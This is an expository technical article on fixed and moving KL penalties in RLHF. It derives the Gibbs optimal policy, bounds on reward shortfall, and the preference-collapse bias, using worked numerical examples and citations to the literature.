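# Fixed and moving KL penalties in RLHF: convergence and bias toward the reference policy

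## What does it mean to keep a fine-tuned model close to a reference?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Most implementations also penalise the language model for drifting away from a reference, usually the model from which this training started. The reference can stay fixed or be updated during training to track the model. These two options produce different final models, even though their formulas look nearly alike.

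### Prompts, policies and rewards

A language model receives a text prompt, x, and produces a text response, y. The response is made of tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each position the model gives a probability to every possible next token. The probability of the whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The policy π is the resulting probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Reinforcement learning generally deals with long chains of states and actions, but many RLHF methods treat the prompt as the state and the entire response as one action, which makes the mathematics much easier (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

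The usual pipeline starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate responses that people wrote. Next comes the reward model, a network trained on human comparisons of responses. It takes in a prompt x and a response y and outputs a single number, r(x, y). In one comparison from PRISM, a dataset that Liu and colleagues use as their running example, a person saw two answers to a question about who the South African president was. The person preferred the answer that named Cyril Ramaphosa and warned that the information might be out of date over one that said only "Jacob Zuma". Comparisons are easier to get right than absolute scores. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an early OpenAI paper on RLHF for language models, found that people struggled to score responses consistently.

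To get from comparisons to numbers, most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It makes the probability of a preference depend only on the difference between two rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

If two responses have equal rewards, the predicted probability that a person prefers either one is 50%. A response whose reward is higher by 1 is preferred with probability 73%, and one whose reward is higher by 3 with probability 95%. Training picks the reward function that makes people's actual choices most probable. Adding 10 to every reward for a prompt changes no predicted preference, so comparisons can reveal only differences in reward. Developers therefore fix the zero point by convention. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), for instance, shifted its scores so that the human-written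 summaries in its dataset averaged 0.

### The objective and its penalty

The last stage of the pipeline adjusts the policy. The reward model is a rough stand-in for human judgement and has seen only a narrow range of text, so the standard objective does not maximise its score alone:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here E is the average over training prompts and over responses drawn from the policy, and π₀ is the reference policy. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, also averaged over prompts. The penalty strength β is a positive number that sets how much each unit of divergence subtracts from the objective. Its effect depends on the scale of the reward, since doubling every reward moves the optimum exactly as halving β does.

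For a single prompt the divergence is the expected log-ratio of the two policies' probabilities:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π₀(y)], summed over all responses y

Suppose only two responses are possible. The reference gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.1, while the trained policy gives each 0.5. The divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If B has a reward of 1 and A has a reward of 0, moving from the reference to the trained policy raises the expected reward from 0.1 to 0.5. The objective at the reference is 0.1, since the penalty there is zero. If β is 0.5, the penalty for moving is about 0.26 and the objective rises to about 0.24, so the move is worthwhile. If β is 1, the penalty slightly exceeds the expected reward and the objective falls just below zero, so staying at the reference or moving less would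 have been better.

Swapping the two distributions in the same calculation gives 0.37 instead of 0.51. This asymmetry is one reason the divergence is not a true distance, although practitioners often call it one. RLHF takes the expectation over the trained policy, a direction known as reverse KL. Lambert explains in *Regularization*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, that reverse KL heavily penalises putting substantial probability where the reference puts little. If the reference had given B a probability of only 0.001, the divergence of the even split would have been 2.76 nats, and it grows without limit as that probability shrinks. The penalty for dropping a response is much smaller, since with the original reference a policy that always answers A has a reverse KL of only ln(1/0.9), about 0.11 nats. The forward KL, which supervised fine-tuning minimises, would be infinite for that policy.

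Despite that leniency, the penalty can still largely serve one of the purposes that Stiennon and colleagues give for it, keeping the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, because real responses are long. If a summary has 30 tokens and the reference gives each of them a probability of one half, the whole summary has a probability of about one in a billion. A policy that always produced it would have a KL divergence of about 21 nats from the reference. The penalty therefore heavily penalizes collapse onto one exact wording, even though it penalizes the loss of a minor alternative very little.

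The penalty's other purpose, according to Stiennon and colleagues, is to keep outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on. Ziegler and colleagues add a third purpose, which is to keep the text coherent and relevant. In their experiments on continuing a passage of fiction in a given style, people judged only the style, so coherence and relevance had to come from the penalty. Without the penalty, a policy trained to raise a sentiment classifier's score wrote strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". Replacing the penalty with a bonus for randomness also produced gibberish, so the penalty contributed the reference model's knowledge of ordinary language and not just variety.

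Fluent text can still be bad, though. A bug in one of Ziegler and colleagues' runs flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. The model still wrote natural language, but it optimised for the worst possible ratings and ended up producing sexually explicit text whatever the starting passage.

### Fixed penalties, proximal terms and clipping

The penalty in the objective above is called fixed because its reference never changes. A proximal term has the same form but measures the divergence from the previous policy, πₜ, where t counts the updates. Maximising the objective with this term gives πₜ₊₁, and the next update then measures divergence from πₜ₊₁.

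| | Fixed penalty | Proximal term used alone |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀) | E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ πₜ) |
| Policy that anchors the penalty | the reference, throughout training | the latest policy, replaced after each update |
| Effect of a large β | the final policy stays near the reference | each update is small |

The different roles of β tend to cause confusion. Under a fixed penalty, β helps determine the exact optimum, a Gibbs policy that compromises between maximizing reward and staying close to the reference. With a proximal term alone, β controls the size of each step, and under exact updates the compromise fades as the steps accumulate.

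Clipping is another way to limit how far the policy moves. It is used in proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm behind most early RLHF systems. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO for robot control and video games. PPO draws a batch of samples from the current policy and then takes several optimisation steps on that batch. For each sampled action, it divides the action's probability under the updated policy by its probability under the policy that drew the batch. It then multiplies this ratio by the advantage, an estimate of how much better than average the action turned out. Once the ratio leaves an interval such as 0.8 to 1.2 in the direction that improves the objective, the objective stops rising. For example, if a token has a positive advantage and started with a probability of 0.10, raising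 its probability above 0.12 does not increase the objective further. Changes that make the objective worse still count in full.

After each batch, the new policy replaces the old one and the clipping interval resets. If each of ten rounds raised the token's probability by the full 20%, it would go from 0.10 to about 0.62. So clipping discourages large single updates, but it does not bound the total distance from the starting model or define a policy at which training should stop.

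Schulman and colleagues also tried replacing clipping with a KL penalty toward the previous policy. The previous policy is the first argument of this KL divergence, the reverse of the order in the RLHF objective. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1, clipping averaged 0.82 at its best setting and the KL penalty 0.74. With neither, the average was −0.39. *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) presents clipping as a heuristic substitute for the proximal KL term. Colletti and Holzinger (2026) show in *KLip-PPO* that the gradient of the clipped objective equals that of a KL penalty whose strength varies from sample to sample and jumps at the edge of the permitted interval. But this penalty compares successive policies and does not involve the starting model.

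A single RLHF run often contains both kinds of restraint. Ziegler and colleagues subtracted β ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] from the reward of each response, which on average gives the fixed penalty. They then optimised the adjusted reward with PPO, which limited each update relative to the last policy. Liu and colleagues describe the penalised objective as defining the target and PPO as a practical procedure for approaching it. A paper that reports "a KL penalty" without naming the policy it is measured against omits the most important detail for this comparison.

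### Where the two penalties come from

The fixed penalty came into RLHF from earlier work on sequence models. Natasha Jaques and colleagues used KL control in 2017 to fine-tune such models with rewards from music theory, and in 2019 they applied related methods to dialogue. Ziegler and colleagues credit both papers for the idea, which they applied to the 774-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2.

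Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences from the reference, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust β. At each step the controller takes the gap between the measured and target divergence as a fraction of the target, clips it to ±0.2, and multiplies β by 1 plus a tenth of the result. With a target of 10 nats and a measured value of 15, the gap is 0.5, which is clipped to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. At that rate β doubles in about 35 steps. The targets were 10 nats for positive sentiment and 6 for vivid description; for summarisation the team kept β constant, at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. In the lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, Lambert traces the controller back to PPO, where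 Schulman and colleagues doubled or halved β whenever the size of an update strayed too far from a target. Their version controlled the distance from the previous policy. Ziegler and colleagues' version adjusts β but keeps the same reference, so the penalty still counts as fixed.

Stiennon and colleagues used the same kind of penalty to train summarisers, with the supervised model as reference. People preferred summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter policy to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. OpenAI's InstructGPT, presented in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), extended the method from summarisation to instructions in general. Its training applied the penalty to each token, again relative to the supervised model, to limit over-optimisation of the reward model, according to *Aligning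 Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). Scores on public language benchmarks dropped despite the penalty, so OpenAI added a term that rewarded the policy for predicting pretraining text. Lambert describes the KL penalty as standard in most RLHF as of 2026, usually with a static reference but sometimes with an earlier checkpoint of the same run, although many recipes for training reasoning models omit it.

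The moving penalty comes from numerical optimisation. Bernard Martinet proposed the proximal-point method in 1970, and R. Tyrrell Rockafellar gave it a general convergence theory in 1976. The method replaces one hard problem with a series of easier ones, each the original problem with an added penalty for distance from the previous solution. Suppose we minimise (x − 3)², starting from 0, with the squared distance moved as the penalty. The first solution is 1.5. If we keep measuring distance from 0, every later solution is also 1.5. If we measure it from the latest solution instead, the next solutions are 2.25 and 2.625, and the sequence approaches the minimum at 3. In *The Issue of Data Drifting in PPO*, Qiang Liu (2026) writes policy updates in this form, with KL divergence as the usual penalty instead of squared distance.

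### Convergence and bias

In the number-line example, both procedures converge, but one converges to the wrong point if the goal is to find the minimum. Whether and where an algorithm converges is therefore a separate question from how far that point is from what people wanted.

Ziegler and colleagues used a sentiment classifier as a known reward, which let them estimate the best reward attainable at a given divergence from the reference and compare their trained policies with it. After two million sample continuations a significant gap remained, and longer training closed most of it. This is evidence about convergence, but it doesn't show that the end point is desirable, because that point is only the best trade-off between the classifier's score and closeness to a language model trained on novels. Policies that moved further from the reference continued to earn more reward, but their text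 became less natural.

A fine-tuned model can fall short of what people wanted in two ways. First, its expected reward can be lower than the highest attainable reward, and under a fixed penalty this reward shortfall generally persists even when the optimisation is perfect. Second, the proxy reward, which is the score used in training, can differ from the quality that people had in mind. A penalty that moves with the policy can remove the reward shortfall, but this may leave people worse off if the proxy is inaccurate for the responses it scores highest.

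## Which policy does a fixed KL penalty select, and how much reward does it give up?

For each prompt, the objective with a fixed penalty has exactly one optimum, the Gibbs policy. This holds when the policy is tabular, meaning that training can set the probability of every response to every prompt independently. Each prompt is then a separate problem, so the formulas can omit the prompt x.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and their rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1. The reference policy earns an expected reward of 0.055, while a policy that always answered C would earn 1. The Gibbs policy's expected reward falls between these two values and depends on β.

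### Deriving the Gibbs policy

Start at the reference and move a little probability from A to C. The expected reward rises, but so does the penalty. To compare the two effects, define an adjusted reward for each response:

r(y) − β ln[π(y)/π₀(y)]

Moving a small amount of probability from one response to another changes the objective by that amount times the difference between their adjusted rewards. At the reference, the logarithms are all zero, so the adjusted rewards of A, B and C are 0, 0.5 and 1, and moving probability toward C raises the objective. As C becomes more likely, its adjusted reward falls, while A's rises as A becomes less likely. Once all three adjusted rewards are equal, no further move increases the objective.

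If c is the common value, then ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] = (r(y) − c)/β for every response. Exponentiating, and choosing c so that the probabilities sum to 1, gives the Gibbs policy:

π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β), summed over all responses

The common adjusted reward c is β ln Z. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier for the constraint that probabilities sum to 1. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses the equal-reward condition to build a training loss that penalises differences in adjusted reward between responses to the same prompt. The responses can come from a policy other than the one being trained.

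With β at 0.5, the factors exp(r/β) for A, B and C are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 0.900, 0.245 and 0.074, which sum to a Z of 1.219. Dividing by Z gives probabilities of 0.739, 0.201 and 0.061, and all three adjusted rewards are now 0.099.

Equal adjusted rewards show that small moves no longer help, but a different policy far away could still be better. To rule that out, rearrange the Gibbs formula into r(y) = β ln[π\*(y)/π₀(y)] + β ln Z and substitute it into the objective for an arbitrary policy π. The reference probabilities cancel, leaving

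J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*)

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The Gibbs policy is therefore the unique maximum, with an objective of β ln Z, and every other policy misses that maximum by

J(π\*) − J(π) = β KL(π ‖ π\*)

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives this proof in a few lines. In the example, a policy that always answers C has a divergence of ln(1/0.061), or 2.80 nats, from the Gibbs policy. The identity implies that its objective is 1.40 below the optimum of 0.099, or −1.30. Direct computation gives the same value, since the reward is 1 and the penalty is 0.5 × ln(1/0.01) = 2.30. This policy has the highest reward, but its penalised objective is much lower than the reference's, which is 0.055.

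The identity reduces training to approaching a known target, although it doesn't determine how fast any algorithm gets there. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) uses it to study errors in a policy's parameters. Near the optimum, the loss in the objective grows roughly with the square of the error, so a small error lowers the objective very little. But this is a loss in the penalised objective, and a policy that matches the Gibbs policy perfectly can still be far from the highest reward.

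The formula is much older than RLHF. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) recounts that physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and that Hilbert Kappen in 2005 and Emanuel Todorov in 2007 independently derived it in control theory. Brian Ziebart derived the special case with a uniform reference in 2010, where the penalty amounts to a bonus for randomness.

### What the reference still decides

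Z is awkward to compute for a language model because it sums over every possible response. It cancels in the ratio of two responses' probabilities, and taking logarithms gives the odds form:

ln[π\*(y)/π\*(y′)] = ln[π₀(y)/π₀(y′)] + [r(y) − r(y′)]/β

The optimal policy's log-odds between two answers equal the reference policy's log-odds plus the reward difference divided by β. In the example, the reference is 90 times as likely to answer A as C. A β of 0.5 multiplies the odds of C against A by e², about 7.4, so A is still about 12 times as likely as C. A β of 0.1 multiplies them by e¹⁰, about 22,000, so C becomes about 245 times as likely as A.

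The odds form contains only differences in reward, which are all that human comparisons can reveal. Zhao shows how direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues in 2023, uses this. DPO solves the odds form for the reward difference and puts the result into the Bradley–Terry model in place of a learned reward. It can then train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. DPO still has a fixed reference and a β.

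When two responses have the same reward, their odds stay the same as in the reference for any β. For example, if C stands for two equally good wordings with reference probabilities of 0.009 and 0.001, the Gibbs policy gives the first wording nine times as often as the second. As β approaches zero, the Gibbs policy approaches the reference restricted to the highest-reward responses and rescaled to sum to 1, and as β grows without limit, it approaches the full reference.

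A response with zero probability under the reference policy keeps zero probability, because the formula multiplies the reference probability by a finite number. The objective also rules out giving such a response positive probability, since the KL divergence would then be infinite. Zhao points out that neural language models usually give every token some probability, so exact zeros are rare, but the probability of a whole sequence can still be extremely small. In principle, a large enough reward can make such a response likely, and how large it must be depends on β.

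### How large the shortfall can be

The Gibbs policy gives some probability to every response that has nonzero probability under the reference. Its expected reward is therefore below the maximum, unless the reference already gives only the best responses. A simple comparison puts an upper bound on this gap.

Let y\* be a best response, with reward r_max. A policy that always gives y\* has a KL divergence of ln(1/π₀(y\*)) from the reference, so its objective is r_max − β ln(1/π₀(y\*)). The Gibbs policy maximises the objective, so it must do at least as well:

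E[r] − β KL(π\* ‖ π₀) ≥ r_max − β ln(1/π₀(y\*)), with the expectation over π\*

Rearranging gives the reward shortfall:

r_max − E[r] ≤ β ln(1/π₀(y\*)) − β KL(π\* ‖ π₀) ≤ β ln(1/π₀(y\*))

The last expression is the useful bound because it depends only on β and the reference probability of one response. In the example, it is β ln 100, or about 4.6β.

| β | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Expected reward | Shortfall | Bound |
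|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.739 | 0.201 | 0.061 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 2.30 |
| 0.2 | 0.259 | 0.315 | 0.426 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | 0.004 | 0.057 | 0.939 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.46 |
| 0.05 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | over 0.999 | 0.9998 | 0.0002 | 0.23 |

At β = 0.5 the bound is useless, since rewards run from 0 to 1 and no policy can fall short by more than 1. At β = 0.1 it guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.54, while the actual expected reward is 0.97. Most of this gap comes from dropping the term β KL(π\* ‖ π₀) in the last step. At β = 0.1 that term is 0.42, because the Gibbs policy is 4.22 nats from the reference. Keeping it would tighten the bound on the shortfall to 0.04, close to the true value of 0.03.

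For small β, the bound also understates the benefit of reducing β further. Going from 0.1 to 0.05 halves the bound but cuts the shortfall by a factor of more than 150. Once C is the most likely response, the remaining shortfall comes mainly from B, whose odds against C shrink exponentially in 1/β.

### Long responses

The bound can be much weaker for long responses than in the three-response example. If the best response has 144 tokens, each with a reference probability of one half, its total reference probability is about e⁻¹⁰⁰, and the bound on the lost reward is about 100β. With rewards between 0 and 1, the bound guarantees nothing unless β is below 0.01. It guarantees a loss of at most 0.1 only if β is about 0.001 or less.

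As β falls, the optimal policy switches to the best response near the value where the bound becomes informative, so the result is not just a weakness of the bound. Suppose every other response has a reward of 0. The log-odds of the best response against all the others are then about −100 + 1/β. At β = 0.02 they are −50, and the optimal policy essentially never gives the best response. At β = 0.01 they are 0, and it gives the best response half the time. At β = 0.005 they are +100, and it gives the best response almost every time.

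If the reference policy gives the best response a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰, the bound on the reward given up would be 3 units at β = 0.03, the value Ziegler and colleagues used for Reddit posts. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response with a 3-unit advantage in reward has a 95% win rate.

Still, one exact wording is usually the wrong thing to look for. Most good answers have many acceptable phrasings, and the argument works just as well for a group of them. Take all responses whose reward is within ε of the maximum, and let q be their combined probability under the reference. A policy that samples from the reference but keeps only this group has a divergence of ln(1/q), so the Gibbs policy's shortfall is at most

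ε + β ln(1/q)

If the reference policy has probability q = 0.01 of giving an answer within ε of the best reward, in any wording, the optimal policy under the fixed penalty loses at most ε + β ln(1/q) ≈ ε + 4.6β in reward, regardless of length. This bound can still grow with length when a good answer depends on many choices. If it needs fifty independent choices, each with a reference probability of 0.1, then ln(1/q) is about 115, even if the wording is otherwise free.

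The reward given up is simplest to calculate for tasks with a checkable answer, where correct responses have a reward of 1 and all others 0. *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (Bai, Yao and Zhang, 2026) shows that the optimal policy's odds of success are exp(1/β) times those of the reference. At β = 0.2 the factor is about 148, which raises a success rate of 50% to 99.3%, but a rate of 0.1% to only 13%. If β is the same for all prompts, the policy therefore gives up the most reward on the prompts that the reference handles worst, which are arguably the ones where training could help most.

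### The reference as a prior

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that the pull toward the reference is part of what training should achieve. Bayesian inference multiplies a prior distribution by the strength of the evidence for each possibility, then renormalises to get a posterior. The Gibbs formula has the same form, with the reference as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and the Gibbs policy as the posterior. In the example with β = 0.5, the prior favours A over C by 90 to 1 and the evidence favours C over A by 7.4 to 1, so the posterior still favours A by 12 to 1. A Bayesian would not call this a shortfall, because evidence of that strength shouldn't overturn such a lopsided prior.

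The objective-gap identity means that maximising the penalised objective is variational inference, a standard way to approximate a posterior by searching for the distribution with the smallest KL divergence from it. Korbak and colleagues write the objective as proportional to the negative divergence. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) also includes the additive constant, which is why the objective can be positive even though a negative divergence cannot.

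This reading separates the choice of a target from the method of reaching it, so training is only one option. Another is to sample from the reference and discard some of the results. Korbak and colleagues mention the simplest form of this, filtering out unacceptable text. Accepting each sampled response with probability exp((r − r_max)/β) reproduces the Gibbs policy exactly. In the three-response example, this accepts about one sample in six at β = 0.5 and one in 94 at β = 0.1. If the best response has a reference probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰ and β is small enough for the Gibbs policy to favour it, the method needs far too many samples to be practical.

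Without the KL penalty, the reward-maximising policy puts all its probability on the best response, or on the best few if they tie. Avoiding this is the strongest reason to want a posterior. Korbak and colleagues call it distribution collapse and argue that it would be undesirable even if the reward were perfect, because a language model should produce a range of text. They concede that translation or summarisation may only need the single best output, but they think a full distribution is still useful there, for example to measure the model's uncertainty.

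They go further and credit RLHF's success to minimising a divergence rather than maximising reward. Their evidence is that maximising reward without the penalty degenerates, while methods that minimise a different divergence, and are not equivalent to reinforcement learning, work about as well as RLHF.

More recent experiments weaken the first half of that argument, at least for mathematics. In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) trained small language models with a reward for correct final answers. In some runs they added a penalty toward a sharpened reference, which made the original model's likely responses even likelier. Lower values of β gave higher accuracy on Math-500 and more stable training. With no penalty, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct finished at 66.9% and did not show the instability seen when the reward was the model's own likelihood. These scores count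 correct answers, so they don't measure variety. They suggest that when a program can check the answer, the penalty lowers accuracy and collapse is less of a worry than Korbak and colleagues feared.

One weakness of the Bayesian reading is that it doesn't determine β. In ordinary Bayesian inference, a model of how the data arose determines how much the evidence counts relative to the prior, whereas in RLHF a developer chooses this weight by setting β. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) therefore describes the result as a generalised Bayes update with a "pseudo-likelihood". Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers little help in choosing such settings. It also doesn't explain why expected reward has been observed to rise roughly in line with the square root of the divergence from the reference during RLHF training.

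The prior is also somewhat suspect, because the reference's probabilities reflect how often a model would write something, not how likely that text is to be a good answer. If the reference answers A 90% of the time because A is a common misconception, the misconception counts as prior knowledge in the Bayesian formula. The case for accepting the shortfall therefore depends on what the reference is good at. Its probabilities are a sensible prior for grammar and general coherence, but a poor one for the specific faults that fine-tuning is supposed to correct. The analogy with Bayes also does not settle whether the Gibbs policy keeps people's preferences in proportion.

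### Several references

If one reference is a questionable prior, a developer might use several. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) solves this case exactly for a penalty of β Σ αᵢ KL(π ‖ πᵢ), where the πᵢ are the references and the positive weights αᵢ sum to 1. Earlier work had optimised only a lower bound on this objective. The weighted sum of divergences equals the divergence from a single combined reference plus a constant that doesn't depend on the policy. The combined reference is the normalised weighted geometric mean of the πᵢ, so a response's probability under it is proportional to the product of its probabilities under the πᵢ, each raised to the power αᵢ. The results above, including the bound on the shortfall, therefore hold with the combined reference in place of the single one.

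Suppose a second reference gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50, and each reference has a weight of one half. The combined reference is about (0.68, 0.22, 0.10). At β = 0.5, the optimal policy's expected reward rises from 0.16 to 0.52, because the combined reference gives C ten times the probability that the first one did.

The geometric mean that results from reverse KL penalties can also rule out a good response. If any one reference gives a response zero probability, so does the combination, however likely the response is under the others. With forward KL penalties, the combined reference is a weighted average, which gives nonzero probability to any response that at least one reference does. Even when no probability is zero, reverse KL penalizes a response more heavily for being unlikely under one reference. If the second reference gave C a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰ and otherwise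 resembled the original, the combined probability of C would be about e⁻⁵², and the bound on the shortfall would grow from 4.6β to about 52β.

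## Does the fixed penalty misrepresent human preferences?

Suppose someone asks a language model to suggest a drink, and 60% of people prefer the answer "coffee" to "tea". A policy that always suggests coffee earns the highest attainable reward, so it has no reward shortfall. But it is biased in another sense, because it gives coffee a probability of 100% while people's preferences divide 60 to 40. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) study this mismatch between a policy's relative probabilities and the proportions of people who prefer each response in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. They argue that a fixed KL penalty causes it even when the reward model captures human preferences perfectly.

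In one of their examples, a restaurant chain is choosing between a new vegan dish and a spicy meat dish. The decision may depend on whether customers' preferences split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80, so a model that distorts the split could mislead the chain.

### How the reference enters the proportions

Xiao and colleagues call a policy preference-matching if it gives each response y a probability proportional to exp(r(y)). For two responses, these probabilities are the Bradley–Terry preferences. For more than two, they are the probabilities that people would choose each response from the whole set under the Plackett–Luce model, the usual extension of Bradley–Terry. At β = 1, the Gibbs policy is instead proportional to π₀(y) exp(r(y)), and the extra factor π₀(y) causes its mismatch with human preferences.

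Take two responses and ignore all others. Let p₀ be the reference's probability for the first response and pᵣ the proportion of people who prefer it. After training at β = 1, the policy's probability for the first response is

p = p₀pᵣ / [p₀pᵣ + (1 − p₀)(1 − pᵣ)]

Suppose people prefer the first of two responses 60 to 40, but the reference policy gives it a probability of 1% and the second 99%. Multiplying each response's reference probability by its share of human preference gives 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.006 for the first and 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396 for the second. The trained policy therefore gives the first response a probability of 0.006/0.402, or about 1.5%. It would give 60% only if the reference policy assigned the two responses equal probabilities.

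Other values of β add another distortion. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) writes the optimum as proportional to π₀(y) p(y)^(1/β), where p is the preference distribution. When β is below 1, the exponent exaggerates the majority's share. The table shows the trained policy's probability for a response that 60% of people prefer.

| β | Reference gives it 50% | Reference gives it 1% |
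|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 2.2% |
| 0.1 | 98.3% | 37% |
| 0.05 | 99.97% | 97% |

A β of about 0.081 would give the correct 60% in the last column but 99.3% in the middle one, so no single β corrects both cases. If the reference policy gives both responses equal probability and the rewards are on the Bradley–Terry scale, Ziegler and colleagues' β of 0.03 would turn a 60 to 40 preference into odds of about 740,000 to 1.

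### Preference collapse under KL and other divergences

Xiao and colleagues use "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the policy almost entirely ignores a minority preference. In their main example, the reference policy gives one of two responses a probability near 0 or 1, and that probability determines the outcome almost regardless of the reward. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) uses the same term for what Korbak and colleagues call distribution collapse, which occurs when there is no KL penalty. The two cases call for opposite adjustments of β.

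A natural suggestion is to change the divergence. According to *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025), Wang and colleagues found in 2023 that models trained with a reverse KL penalty expressed a limited range of political views, and blamed the penalty. Reverse KL belongs to the f-divergences, which have the form Σ π₀(y) f(π(y)/π₀(y)) for a convex function f with f(1) = 0. Reverse KL has f(u) = u ln u and forward KL has f(u) = −ln u. Setting the marginal gain equal across responses, as in the derivation of the Gibbs policy, gives

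π(y) = π₀(y) g((r(y) − c)/β), where g is the inverse of f′ and c makes the probabilities sum to 1

The reference probability is still a multiplier, so responses with equal rewards keep the reference's odds for any f. Xiao and colleagues' formula omits c, which cancels from the odds only for reverse KL, but their conclusion is still correct. They add that the other divergences are worse in one respect, because the policy would not be preference-matching even with a uniform reference and β = 1.

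For forward KL, the formula becomes βπ₀(y)/(c − r(y)). GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) also derive this formula in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. In the example with a 1 to 99 reference and β = 1, it gives the preferred response a probability of 1.7% instead of 1.5%.

This result conflicts with the common intuition that minimizing reverse KL fits a single peak of a distribution while minimizing forward KL covers all of them. GX-Chen and colleagues say the intuition applies when the policy is too simple to match its target, like a single bell curve fitted to two peaks. A flexible policy can match the target under either divergence, so the shape of the target matters more. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) still attributes mode collapse to reverse KL. Its method approximates forward KL by adding a loss that pulls the policy toward a target distribution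 within each group of sampled responses. Such a loss might preserve variety during imperfect training, but if the target has only one large peak, matching it more closely won't produce a diverse policy.

### Replacing the penalty with an entropy bonus

Xiao and colleagues work backwards from the policy they want. For k possible responses, they write the objective as Σ πᵢ[rᵢ + R(πᵢ)], with an unknown function R in place of the KL penalty. At the optimum, rᵢ + R(πᵢ) + πᵢR′(πᵢ) must be the same for every response. Preference matching requires rᵢ = ln πᵢ plus a constant. Since R + πR′ is the derivative of πR(π), combining the two conditions gives

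d/dπ [πR(π)] = −ln π + constant

and integrating and dividing by π gives

R(π) = −ln π + C₁ + C₂/π

The terms C₁ and C₂/π do not affect the optimum because their expected values are the same for every policy. The expected value of the remaining term, −ln π(y), is the Shannon entropy H(π), which is larger when a policy spreads its probability more widely. The new objective is therefore E[r(y)] + H(π). The entropy bonus must have a weight of 1, since any other weight would exaggerate or flatten the preferences as β does.

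*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) splits the negative KL divergence into H(π) plus the expected value of ln π₀(y). At β = 1, the usual objective therefore already contains the entropy bonus, plus a second term that rewards text to which the reference policy assigns high probability. Preference matching removes this second term. The same paper concludes that the KL penalty prevents collapse, because the optimal policy gives every response a nonzero probability if the reference does. This is correct, but the protection is weak because a nonzero probability can still be very small, such as 1 in 740,000.

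The removed term also contained the reference model's knowledge of language. Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B and measured their perplexity, the inverse of the typical probability per token. For OPT-1.3B, perplexity was 2,343.56 with the entropy bonus and about 7.2 with the KL penalty (the paper prints both 7.24 and 7.14). The difference was much smaller for Llama-2-7B, 7.15 against 5.48, but one of the sample outputs was the word "thank" repeated over and over.

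They suspect the cause is the number of possible responses. OPT-1.3B has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, and almost all sequences of tokens are meaningless. If only one sequence in e¹⁰⁰ makes sense, sensible text needs a reward about 100 units higher than nonsense for the preference-matching policy to produce it half the time. Reward models learn from comparisons between readable answers, so nothing in their training produces such a gap. Ziegler and colleagues' earlier experiment with a randomness bonus also produced gibberish.

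### Using the reference as a filter

The conditional version of the method reintroduces the reference policy to limit nonsense. Responses with a reference probability of at least α get the entropy bonus, and all others get the ordinary KL penalty with β = 1. At the optimum, responses that meet the threshold have probabilities proportional to exp(r), so their proportions match preferences. The rest have probabilities proportional to π₀ exp(r), so unlikely text stays rare.

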